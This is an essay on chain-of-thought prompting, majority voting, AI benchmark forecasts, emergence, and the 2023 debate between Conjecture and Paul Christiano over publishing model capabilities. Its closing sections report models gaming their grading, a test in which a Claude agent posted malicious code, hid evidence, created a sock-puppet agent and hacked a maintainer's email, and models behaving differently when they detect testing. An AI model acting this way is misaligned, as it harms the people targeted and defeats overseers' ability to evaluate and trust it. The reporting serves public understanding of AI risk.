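The vote gives 25, although six of the ten solutions are wrong. If these shares are the model's true probabilities, a single solution is right 40% of the time, but a vote over enough independent solutions will almost always give 25, because the correct answer only has to get more votes than any one wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right 30% of the time.

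Voting can also reduce accuracy. If four in ten solutions gave the wrong answer, 40, and three in ten gave the correct answer, 25, a large enough vote would nearly always choose 40, and the chance of a correct result would fall from 30% to almost zero. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong solutions give the same answer. If each solution has a 60% chance of being right, a vote of three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. If each has a 40% chance, the vote is right only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

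On GSM8K the gains were large in all four of these models:

| Model | One solution | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Codex | 60.1% | 78.0% |

With voting, both of the strongest models scored far above the old record of 55%, without a trained verifier. PaLM gained only 6.3 points on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, compared with 17.9 before, which is at least consistent with the arithmetic above. The scores for one solution differ by up to three points from those Wei and colleagues report for the same models and eight examples. This is another reason to give little weight to PaLM's two-point lead over the earlier record without voting.

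Kojima and colleagues combined the step-by-step sentence with a vote over 40 solutions. With no examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 70.1% on GSM8K this way, compared with 12.5% when it answered directly.

The method takes more computation, because the model writes 40 solutions instead of one. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10, because those give most of the benefit. They also found that an answer is more likely to be right when more of the solutions agree on it.

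"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" used voting to retest tasks where the researchers Ye and Durrett had found that written steps could hurt performance. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answers, 81.0% with one chain of thought and 88.4% with a vote over 40 chains. This supports written steps less than it appears to, because the model had only one attempt at each direct answer.

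### Why people accepted it

By the end of 2022, researchers had found the gain in models from two companies and on many sets of questions, both with examples by several writers and with no examples. Not all of this evidence was independent, since Wei and Wang were authors on each other's papers, and Kojima's team included researchers at Google and thanked Wei for discussions. But all three teams described their prompts in detail and tested publicly available OpenAI models, so anyone with an account could check the main result in an afternoon. Outsiders such as Ye and Durrett did test the technique. They objected that it sometimes hurt performance, but did not dispute the gains on arithmetic.

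Chain-of-thought prompting was easy to try, which must have helped it gain acceptance. A verifier requires thousands of worked solutions and a second large model, whereas chain-of-thought prompting requires only a few examples or one sentence, and a longer answer. Researchers could easily test the claim if they doubted it, and they risked publishing a score that a rival could beat with a better prompt if they ignored it.

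The technique soon became part of how researchers test models. Google's April 2022 report on PaLM already used it for arithmetic and commonsense questions, according to a comparison table by Kojima and colleagues. BIG-Bench Hard followed in October, a selection from BIG-Bench, which is a collection of more than 200 language tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), its creators kept 23 tasks on which no reported model had beaten the average human rater. GPT-3, PaLM and other models that answered these tasks directly had stayed below that level. *Chain of Code* (2023) notes that BIG-Bench Hard comes with ready-made chain-of-thought prompts.

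BIG-Bench Hard became a standard test, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) describes it and its parent, BIG-Bench, as de facto benchmarks for general reasoning. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) explains that MGSM, another benchmark from 2022, was designed to test chain-of-thought reasoning in several languages. By contrast, MMLU had allowed no written working two years earlier.

Developers also began to include worked solutions in training. In October 2022 Google released the Flan models, which it had fine-tuned on about 1,800 tasks, including questions with worked solutions. For *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without those solutions and tested it on BIG-Bench Hard with examples in the prompt. Without them, the score fell from 35.2% to 12.0% when the model wrote out steps, and from 39.3% to 30.0% when it answered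 directly. One small model is limited evidence, but the result suggests that training on worked solutions helped even when the model did not write out steps.

The December survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) covers more than twenty variations and extensions of the technique, which suggests how quickly the field had taken it up. In some, the model writes a short program instead of prose. In others, it splits a hard question into easier ones and answers them in order. Minerva, the mathematics model whose scores had surprised forecasters that summer, also used chain-of-thought prompting.

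Huang and Chang describe a line of work that looks more important now than it probably did then. In a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, a model writes chains of thought for many questions, and researchers fine-tune it on the chains that end in the right answer. The improved model then writes better chains for the next round. Other researchers found that they could do something similar without knowing the right answers, by using the answers the model gave most consistently. The developers of later reasoning models also trained them on reasoning the models had written themselves, at a much larger scale.

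### Questions that remained open

The experiments of 2022 established that chain-of-thought prompting made large models considerably more accurate on problems with several steps, but not why. The ablations had ruled out some simple explanations, and a test by Wang and colleagues made the remaining ones harder to believe. Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the worked examples with random ones but kept the final answers, so that one example now contained 7 + 6 = 5. LaMDA's score on GSM8K fell only from 17.1% to 14.9%. Huang and Chang report that another team similarly found that models could still reason when the examples in the prompt were invalid. It mattered more that the steps were relevant to the question and in a sensible order. Apparently the model did not learn arithmetic from the examples. It may have learned what kind of text to write, but in 2022 this was only a plausible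 guess.

Researchers also did not know whether the written steps were faithful, meaning that they reflected what actually produced the answer. Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought offers a view of how a model might have reached its answer, but they left open how to fully describe the computation behind an answer and whether the model was really reasoning. Their experiment that placed the reasoning after the answer shows that text written before the answer makes a difference, but not that the answer follows from that text in the way a reader would assume. Kojima and colleagues found incorrect reasoning in 6% of the correct MultiArith answers they sampled. Huang and Chang concluded that models might be producing text that resembles reasoning, and that most studies had looked only at final answers.

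The evidence on small models was also unclear. Prompting alone did little for them in arithmetic, but Cobbe's team had already shown that a small model could benefit from being trained to write its working. Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions. With only an instruction, it scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard when it wrote steps (33.9%) than when it answered directly (26.2%). With examples in the prompt, it scored lower when it wrote steps (35.2%) than when it answered directly (39.3%). By then, several teams had started to train small models on chains of thought written by large ones.

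## The forecasts that 2022 overturned

In August 2021, five months before Google researchers published their chain-of-thought results, Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest to forecast AI progress. Steinhardt is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and one of the creators of MATH and MMLU. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind estimated the best score that any system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They assigned probabilities across the possible scores, so readers could later check how unlikely the forecasters had considered the actual result. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, adds that the forecasters had access to experts and extensive evidence.

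| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double in a year, but it rose more than sevenfold. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The other two results were less surprising. On one of them, adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures robustness, progress was slower than the forecasters expected.

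Steinhardt had thought the MATH forecasts were too bold, if anything. They put accuracy at 52% in 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have extended to 50%. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which might explain part of the miss. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, thought a wider distribution might have covered the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, whose forecast didn't have this limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

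Lucky timing also contributed to the forecast's error. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model that Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced in *Minerva* on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If they had announced it a day later, the published record would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. But 50.3% was also far above the forecasts for 2023 (21%) and 2024 (31%), so the timing explains little of the error.

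### What the forecasters had to go on

The 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on mathematics exercises and then fine-tuned on MATH. It gave direct answers. The largest GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored 5.2%. Its prompt contained eight example problems with only their final answers, because full solutions took up too much space. It could write at most 20 tokens, which left almost no room to show any working.

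Hendrycks and colleagues tested written steps once, on GPT-2, and its MATH score fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote a full solution before its answer. They suspected that early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution, and thought that written solutions might help once models became more reliable. This was a good guess, but the forecasters had no result showing that written steps or majority voting could raise a MATH score, and their only evidence on written steps was the drop in GPT-2's score. Cobbe's work on word problems appeared after the contest had stopped taking forecasts.

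Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, and concluded that progress would require new algorithms. The estimate can be reconstructed from the earlier scores. A 15-fold increase in parameters, from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion, had raised the score by 1.5 points, from 5.4% to 6.9%. Another 33 points would take 22 more such increases, and 15²² is about 10²⁶. Multiplying that by GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters gives roughly 10³⁵. Minerva passed 40% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters.

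### Where Minerva's gain came from

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) made Minerva by training three sizes of PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*). They kept the formulas, which the usual methods of cleaning web text often remove. Their MATH prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, so the models wrote out steps before answering. The last column below shows results with majority voting, over 256 solutions to each problem for the two smaller models and 64 for the largest.

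| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical training | With training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

In the bottom row, mathematical training added 24.8 points and voting added another 16.7. Without either, the largest PaLM had beaten the old record by only 1.9 points, even with chain-of-thought prompting. Prompting a huge general model this way would therefore have left the MATH score below the forecast of 12.7%.

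Written steps may have contributed more than 1.9 points. The paper gives no direct-answer scores on MATH for PaLM or Minerva, so this table can't isolate their effect. The gain from mathematical training probably also depended on written steps, because much of the training text consisted of derivations, and learning to write derivations helps a model little if it has to answer immediately. Voting depends on written steps more clearly, because sampling many direct answers mostly recovers the answer to which the model already assigned the highest probability.

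The result exceeded the forecast by 37.6 points, of which voting accounts for 16.7. Without voting, Minerva would still have beaten the forecast by 20.9 points, and written steps may have been necessary for anything from a small part of that margin to all of it. Chain of thought seems to have been essential to a large share of the surprise, but not enough to cause any surprise on this benchmark by itself.

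The effect of model size is also hard to separate from the other factors. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva, with its mathematical training, scored 14.1% on a single attempt, higher than both the forecast and a PaLM model more than sixty times its size. The 540-billion-parameter Minerva scored 33.6%. However, the largest model processed only 26 billion tokens in its extra training, while the smallest processed 164 billion, so the comparison probably understates the effect of size.

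Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, on the MATH problems under the same conditions. It scored 19.1% without voting. A publicly available model had therefore passed the forecast while the published record was still 6.9%. There is no direct-answer score for this model either, but the published record clearly understated what existing models could do.

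These scores are based only on final answers. In a sample of problems that the 62-billion-parameter model answered correctly, about 8% of the solutions contained faulty reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. The team found little sign that the models had memorised the test. They searched the mathematical web pages for 100 problems the model had solved and found none of them, and changing the wording or numbers in 20 others did not consistently lower its accuracy. Most of the jump in scores therefore seems to reflect a real improvement.

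Chain of thought does not explain why forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU by about 11 points. DeepMind's Chinchilla had the best overall score in June 2022, and it answered directly. Minerva did use written steps and voting on the scientific and mathematical subjects, which together raised its score on them from 63.9% to 75.0%, but those subjects are only part of the benchmark.

### Later results

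In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasons. He looked at past trends and also listed specific ways to improve on Minerva, including a larger model, more mathematical data and better use of chain of thought. A year later, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's updated forecast range for MATH included the result, but its MMLU forecast was again far too low.

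The 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematics. Its training included its own step-by-step solutions that reached the right answer. Steinhardt credited this training with about 8 points of the gain, and admitted that he had been thinking of better prompting rather than training of this kind. He had also forgotten that a larger model would be trained on more data. He attributed the gains on MMLU mainly to bigger models, with little contribution from chain of thought.

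The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. In its first stage, the superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. Participants could update their forecasts after Minerva appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to what actually happened:

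| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These misses probably have more than one cause, and chain of thought was already public by the time the tournament ended. The misses also don't reflect a general pessimism about technology, since the same participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

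A review by Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite error, that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. Still, Lifland writes in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* that the MATH result forced him to adjust his intuitions and helped move his median date for very advanced AI forward to about 2050.

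### Extrapolating from one kind of prompt

The individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly. Extrapolation is therefore a sensible default, but it requires choosing which scores to extrapolate from.

PaLM's scores on the GSM8K word problems show how much this choice can matter. Suppose a forecaster in early 2022 has scores for the two smaller models and wants to predict the largest model's score. The projections below use the simplest method, which is to assume, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for MATH, that the score rises by the same number of points each time the parameter count is multiplied by the same factor.

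| Prompt | 8 billion | 62 billion | Projected for 540 billion | Measured at 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4.9% | 9.6% | 14.6% | 17.9% |
| Chain of thought | 4.1% | 29.9% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The projection from direct answers is only about three points too low as a forecast of the largest model's direct-answer score, but 42 points too low as a forecast of what that model can do. The projection from chain-of-thought scores is almost exactly right, though a line through two points will sometimes be accurate by chance.

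Nothing in the smallest model's results suggests this. At 8 billion parameters, writing out the steps slightly lowers the score, so a forecaster who compared the two prompts at that size would reasonably have dropped chain of thought and based the forecast on direct answers. The MATH experiment on GPT-2 could mislead people in the same way.

A developer can predict some things about a new model very accurately. Bowman describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, from small models that together used about 0.1% of GPT-4's resources. But a developer can't work out from the predicted loss which tasks the model will be able to do, and Bowman compares paying for a larger model to "buying a mystery box". He gives chain-of-thought reasoning as an example. Even with the finished model, somebody still had to find the right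 prompt to discover this ability.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Some researchers concluded from results like these that large models gain abilities abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Typically, models score no better than chance across a wide range of sizes, then clearly better above some threshold. On one set of arithmetic problems, the threshold was 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and 68 billion for LaMDA models, and smaller models scored near zero. If abilities appear this way, forecasters cannot predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

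"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" applies the concept of emergence to techniques as well as abilities. It calls a technique emergent if it fails to improve performance, or worsens it, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting is one of its main examples. In LaMDA, chain-of-thought prompting did better than asking for a direct answer on math word problems only when training compute reached about 10²³ operations.

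Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the way researchers score answers can create the jump. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At 90% per digit this becomes 35%, and at 97% it becomes 74%. The model gets steadily better at producing digits, but its score for whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. According to Quanta Magazine, when the team gave partial credit on addition problems, larger models improved gradually and predictably.

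Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in the original paper. They noted that exact scoring can hide gradual progress, and found that on six tasks where small models still scored near chance, the models were already assigning more probability to the right answers. But they argued that jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right, and that the smoother measure didn't predict the model size at which scores would jump.

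Later work has not settled the matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses a continuous measure, the probability models gave to the correct option on MMLU, and still finds a sharp improvement once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under continuous measures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested.

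The reply by Schaeffer's team concerns what their abstract calls "fixed model outputs", meaning the same answers scored in two ways. Chain-of-thought prompting changes the answers themselves, so the reply explains less of its effect than it might seem to. The largest PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K with direct answers and 56.9% with chain of thought, under the same scoring rule. A more lenient rule would not have turned the direct answers into worked solutions. A forecaster with a perfectly smooth measure of direct answers could have predicted them very well and still missed the 39-point gain from chain of thought.

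Their argument may still explain part of the steep rise within chain-of-thought scores. If a problem takes four steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves about 6% of such problems. At 90% per step, it solves about 66%. The apparent threshold near 100 billion parameters could therefore come from fairly steady improvement in single steps. Measuring accuracy on single steps might have let a forecaster predict the rise, but only if the forecaster had thought to ask the models for steps.

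The Word in Context vocabulary test shows how a prompt can affect an apparent threshold. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might explain its chance-level score. PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues present this as a case where greater scale was enough. But GPT-3 had reportedly already scored 69% with a prompt Brockman wrote in 2020. That is a single informal report, but if it is right, neither GPT-3's design nor its size kept it from beating chance.

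*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends comparing several kinds of prompt before claiming that an ability is emergent, and treating the prompting method as part of what the test measures. The same advice makes sense for forecasts, as long as the comparison includes the largest model available. Hendrycks and colleagues compared direct answers with written solutions in 2021, but they tested the written solutions on GPT-2, which was too small to benefit from them.

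## The 2023 dispute over finding and sharing such techniques

In 2023, people worried about AI risk argued over whether safety researchers should look for hidden abilities in existing models and publish what they find, with chain-of-thought prompting as their test case. If someone had measured the technique on GPT-3 in 2020 and published the scores, forecasters in 2021 would have had better evidence, but AI developers would also have had the technique sooner.

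On 15 February 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, partly in answer to Paul Christiano, who by then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Christiano had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He had argued that this work did little to speed up AI, and that avoiding it would have created an overhang. He replied to Conjecture in the comments. On 31 July he made a fuller case in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote at the request of the centre's evaluation team, later METR.

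### The case for leaving abilities hidden

Conjecture addressed readers who see more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI will cause a catastrophe because its goals differ from those people intended. It argued that, given this belief, speeding up public progress towards such AI is obviously bad, and anyone who does so deliberately needs overwhelming evidence that it is necessary.

A common justification for finding and sharing such techniques is that discovering a model's hidden abilities early prevents a worse surprise later. In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture answers that nobody can clearly separate closing an overhang from discovering a new capability, and uses chain of thought as its example. By Conjecture's account, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and labs began fine-tuning models to use it once it was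 public. Conjecture says this delay "drastically slowed down progress".

Conjecture also argued that developers have no theory for determining which abilities are safe in which models. Something harmless in GPT-3 may be dangerous in GPT-4, and the sooner developers learn a technique, the sooner they will build it into new models. Because any one group can speed up AI without the others' agreement, and can gain money and prestige by doing so, Conjecture thought people would too easily accept weak arguments for speeding it up. Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment at DeepMind, doubted that this described safety researchers. Shah thought they felt more pressure to avoid capabilities work than to do it.

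The history only partly supports Conjecture. Training on worked solutions spread after Wei's team published, including in Google's Flan models, but Cobbe's team had already done it. Publication therefore encouraged this kind of training but didn't start it. The delay was about eighteen months, not a few years.

The hobbyists had posted the technique openly, but it went unnoticed for a while. This is weak evidence that careful researchers could delay such a technique by staying silent.

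### "Almost ~0 effect"

Christiano disputed most of Conjecture's account of the history. He thought that chain of thought became popular once models were capable enough to use it productively, around the time of PaLM, and doubted that the researchers behind GSM8K and Minerva had got it from AI Dungeon. In his view, it is what people try when they want a model to do mathematics, and labs had discussed it many times. He estimated that the delay had "almost ~0 effect on timelines", meaning the time left until very powerful AI, and that any effect must have come from slower growth in investment.

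Conjecture replied that several sources had traced the idea to AI Dungeon. That origin matters less if the academics would have found the technique anyway, because silence from the hobbyists would not have delayed it. More importantly, Conjecture argued that chain of thought made models more impressive and useful, which attracted investment, and that earlier investment compounds. The two sides therefore agreed on how a delay could have mattered but disagreed about the size of the effect. Neither estimated how much investment a delay would have affected.

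Christiano's claim about capable models is only partly right. Kojima's team found that the original GPT-3 could already use the technique on easy problems. But even with written steps, the largest LaMDA model solved few of the harder GSM8K problems, a result that would have done little to interest investors.

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano adds the example of LangChain and AutoGPT, tools for building agents that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. He writes that these tools caught on before they worked well in practice, and that people had developed such tools independently several times. The independent development supports his view that such ideas are hard to miss, but the early popularity fits poorly with the claim that a technique spreads when models are ready for it. Access to models probably explains more, because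 few people could use a capable model in mid-2020 and anyone could by 2023.

They also disagreed about how much any single discovery matters. Conjecture thought the approach of training ever larger general language models was partly a historical accident, and that the field might have developed differently if GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn attention to it. Christiano pointed out that progress also depends on chips, funding, trained researchers and commercial demand, which limits how much one idea can change.

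### Do early gains compound?

Conjecture illustrated the danger with a graph of two exponential curves, one raised slightly early on. A line marked the date when someone first deploys a lethal AI, which came much sooner on the raised curve.

Shah objected that an exponential model does not support this conclusion. Suppose capability doubles every year, and a new technique immediately raises it by 10%. Without the technique, the field would have made the same progress in about 50 days, because 2 to the power 50/365 is about 1.10. So although the absolute difference in capability keeps growing, every later milestone arrives about 50 days early, whether the discovery comes ten years before the milestone or one.

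The raised curve on the graph arrived much earlier because the "small" increase was huge. Shah estimated that it equalled all the progress the field would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. A researcher would need something like a training method that achieved GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's compute to have that effect.

Conjecture answered that it only meant the graph to remind readers that effects compound. It gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. But if all other investment grows at the same rate, the discovery's share of the total and the time it saves stay the same. Shah also asked why Conjecture measured the effect in dollars, and why the discovery would be worth the same amount if someone made it later.

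Early gains can matter more under other kinds of growth. One commenter suggested hyperbolic growth, in which progress accelerates until it becomes infinite at a definite date. In the simplest version, the time remaining until that date is inversely proportional to the current level, so a 10% gain shortens it by one eleventh. That is about 22 months if 20 years remain, but only about two months if two years remain. Progress might look like this if AI systems did more and more of the research themselves. Conjecture could therefore still be right that early discoveries are especially dangerous, but its exponential model doesn't support that claim, a point on which the commenter agreed with Shah.

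### Losing time now and regaining it later

Christiano thought that speeding up progress now tends to slow it down later. If someone makes an easy improvement today, it is no longer available next year, when more people with more funding are looking for one. He suggested that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because building products, training researchers and improving chips also take time. Slower progress later would make up the other half year.

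He also thought that later time is worth more, because researchers will be able to study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments will take the risk more seriously. If r is the number of years regained for each year lost, and v is the value of a later year relative to a year now, the net effect of losing a year is r × v − 1 present years. The trade breaks even when r × v = 1, as in Christiano's example of r = 0.5 and v = 2.

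His July post gives the same best guess of 0.5 for improvements to language model agents, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. This table shows the net effect across that range.

| Years regained (r) | Net effect if v = 1 | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 4 | v needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | none is enough |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0 | 4 |
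| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 | +1.00 | 2 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.50 | +2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.80 | +2.60 | 1.11 |

If later time is worth twice as much as time now, speeding up breaks even at Christiano's best guess, and the net effect across his range runs from a loss of one year to a gain of 0.8 years. If later time is worth no more than time now, speeding up is harmful everywhere in the range. The formula makes the disagreement precise, but settling it requires better estimates of r and v.

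According to a footnote in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, r can also be negative. If every part of AI development moved one day faster, powerful AI would arrive one day sooner, so r must average zero across all kinds of progress. Christiano expected it to be above zero for software and well below zero for chips. With r = −0.2 and v = 2, a one-year speedup would lose the equivalent of 1.4 years.

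r is probably near the top of the range for chain of thought. Christiano called people not having thought of it a particularly bad reason for progress to be slow, because they can fix that quickly. A new prompt needs no new chips or training run, and it works at once on every model large enough to benefit.

There is little evidence about the general value of r. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts reported preliminary, unpublished work on trends in AI and other technologies, in which a large advance did not seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards. That would put r near zero, but the dataset was small and the commenter described the statistics as far from rigorous. Christiano writes that the previous ten years of AI are strong evidence against this, though he gives no data.

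Another commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* described two imaginary extremes. In one, an undiscovered technique is the only thing standing between the world and very powerful AI, so none of the time lost by finding it early is recovered. In the other, pressing a button produces years of progress at once and then stops all research for the same number of years, so all the lost time is recovered. The commenter thought it prudent to leave overhangs alone, since nobody can be sure of being close to the second case. Shah replied that this amounted to rejecting anything with a downside, however large its benefits. The commenter then made the weaker claim that closing an overhang usually does more harm than good, but Shah still wanted an argument for it.

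Christiano still did not recommend speeding up AI. He thought faster progress had probably been good for safety until about GPT-3 and bad since then, though less bad than people assumed. He tentatively guessed that improving agents was good for safety, but he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it for that reason.

### Publishing what models can do

Christiano wanted the evaluation team to share its test tasks, its results and its descriptions of what models do well and badly, and his case for publication doesn't depend on regaining time. He would also have included details of agent design that might slightly improve on existing systems, if the team could not easily separate them from the results.

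His main reason was that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions. For example, a developer may protect it poorly against theft, and governments respond largely to the dangerous abilities they know about. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any faster progress.

This estimate depends partly on who learns from published results. Christiano argued that they mainly inform outsiders, because people who work with language models already have a good sense of what the models can do. Chain of thought fits this argument poorly. Even Cobbe's team at OpenAI did not rely on prompting in 2021, so a published score would probably have taught the experts something too.

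In the February comments, Christiano had also estimated how much safety research in general speeds up AI by accident. He multiplied three numbers:

- Safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of the field.
- Each of them speeds up AI about 10% as much as they would if they were trying to.
- Speeding up AI by a month does about ten times as much harm as a month's extra progress in safety does good.

The harm is then 1% to 10% of the benefit. Christiano noted that other people would replace the middle figure of 10% with something like 100%, which raises the harm to between 10% and 100% of the benefit. For a safety researcher who discovered a technique like chain-of-thought prompting, the ratio of harm to benefit would be at least that high, given how much this one prompt raised scores. His estimate is therefore reassuring about ordinary safety research but has little bearing on deliberate searches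 for hidden abilities.

A reader of the July post concluded that it was good to share test results, as well as prompts and other methods that bring out an ability without adding computation that people can't follow, but not methods for training the underlying model. This distinction is hard to maintain because a prompting method can become part of training, as chain of thought did.

### How the predictions turned out

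In February 2023 Christiano asked what significant gain had come from fine-tuning models to use chain of thought, and noted that it was not part of ChatGPT, Codex or AlphaCode. The challenge was fair at the time, but Conjecture was right that training on written steps would matter, as the reasoning models released since 2024 have shown. This does not show that the eighteen-month delay gained much time, because those models arrived more than two years after the technique became widely known.

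Christiano thought agents built from language models were unusually safe because they pursued a goal through steps that a person could understand and would approve of. One commenter on the July post expected developers to turn instead to end-to-end training, in which the model attempts whole tasks in complicated environments and is rewarded for the result. Christiano guessed this would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, probably less than RLHF. He expected the gaps between immediate answers, chain of thought and tool use to widen.

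The commenter was right about the direction of training. Christiano underestimated how much training would help, but he was right that written reasoning would remain important.

This also weakened another of his expectations. In July 2023, he thought agents could reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking occurred, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. He reasoned that such agents did not need a measurable goal that a model can exploit, but end-to-end training gives them one.

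By November 2026, when Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he was warning that models were learning to game their grading. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his example, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge, and encountered a human maintainer. It hid the evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user to vouch for the request, and hacked the maintainer's email. A single incident doesn't show how common this behavior is, and this one goes well beyond exploiting a score. Agents had also become very useful by then, so it is arguable whether useful agents or serious reward hacking came first. But Christiano's 2023 reason for expecting a period of useful agents without serious reward hacking no longer holds.

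His argument for understanding what models can do has held up better. One of his 2023 examples of a dangerous mistake was a developer wrongly believing that a model can't tell a test from the real world. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying in a lecture that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested". He added that they were already adjusting their behaviour accordingly.

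Christiano's overall advice now sounds much closer to Conjecture's. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within that year unless development slows.

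Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which could take six to twelve months. He argued that such improvements spread easily even without theft, and that if a lab slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

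This new advice is consistent with Christiano's 2023 argument. He considered faster progress tolerable then because it would leave more time later, when time would be more valuable. If superintelligence may be a year away, there is little later time to gain, and time is already more valuable now. In February 2023 he had already written that faster progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

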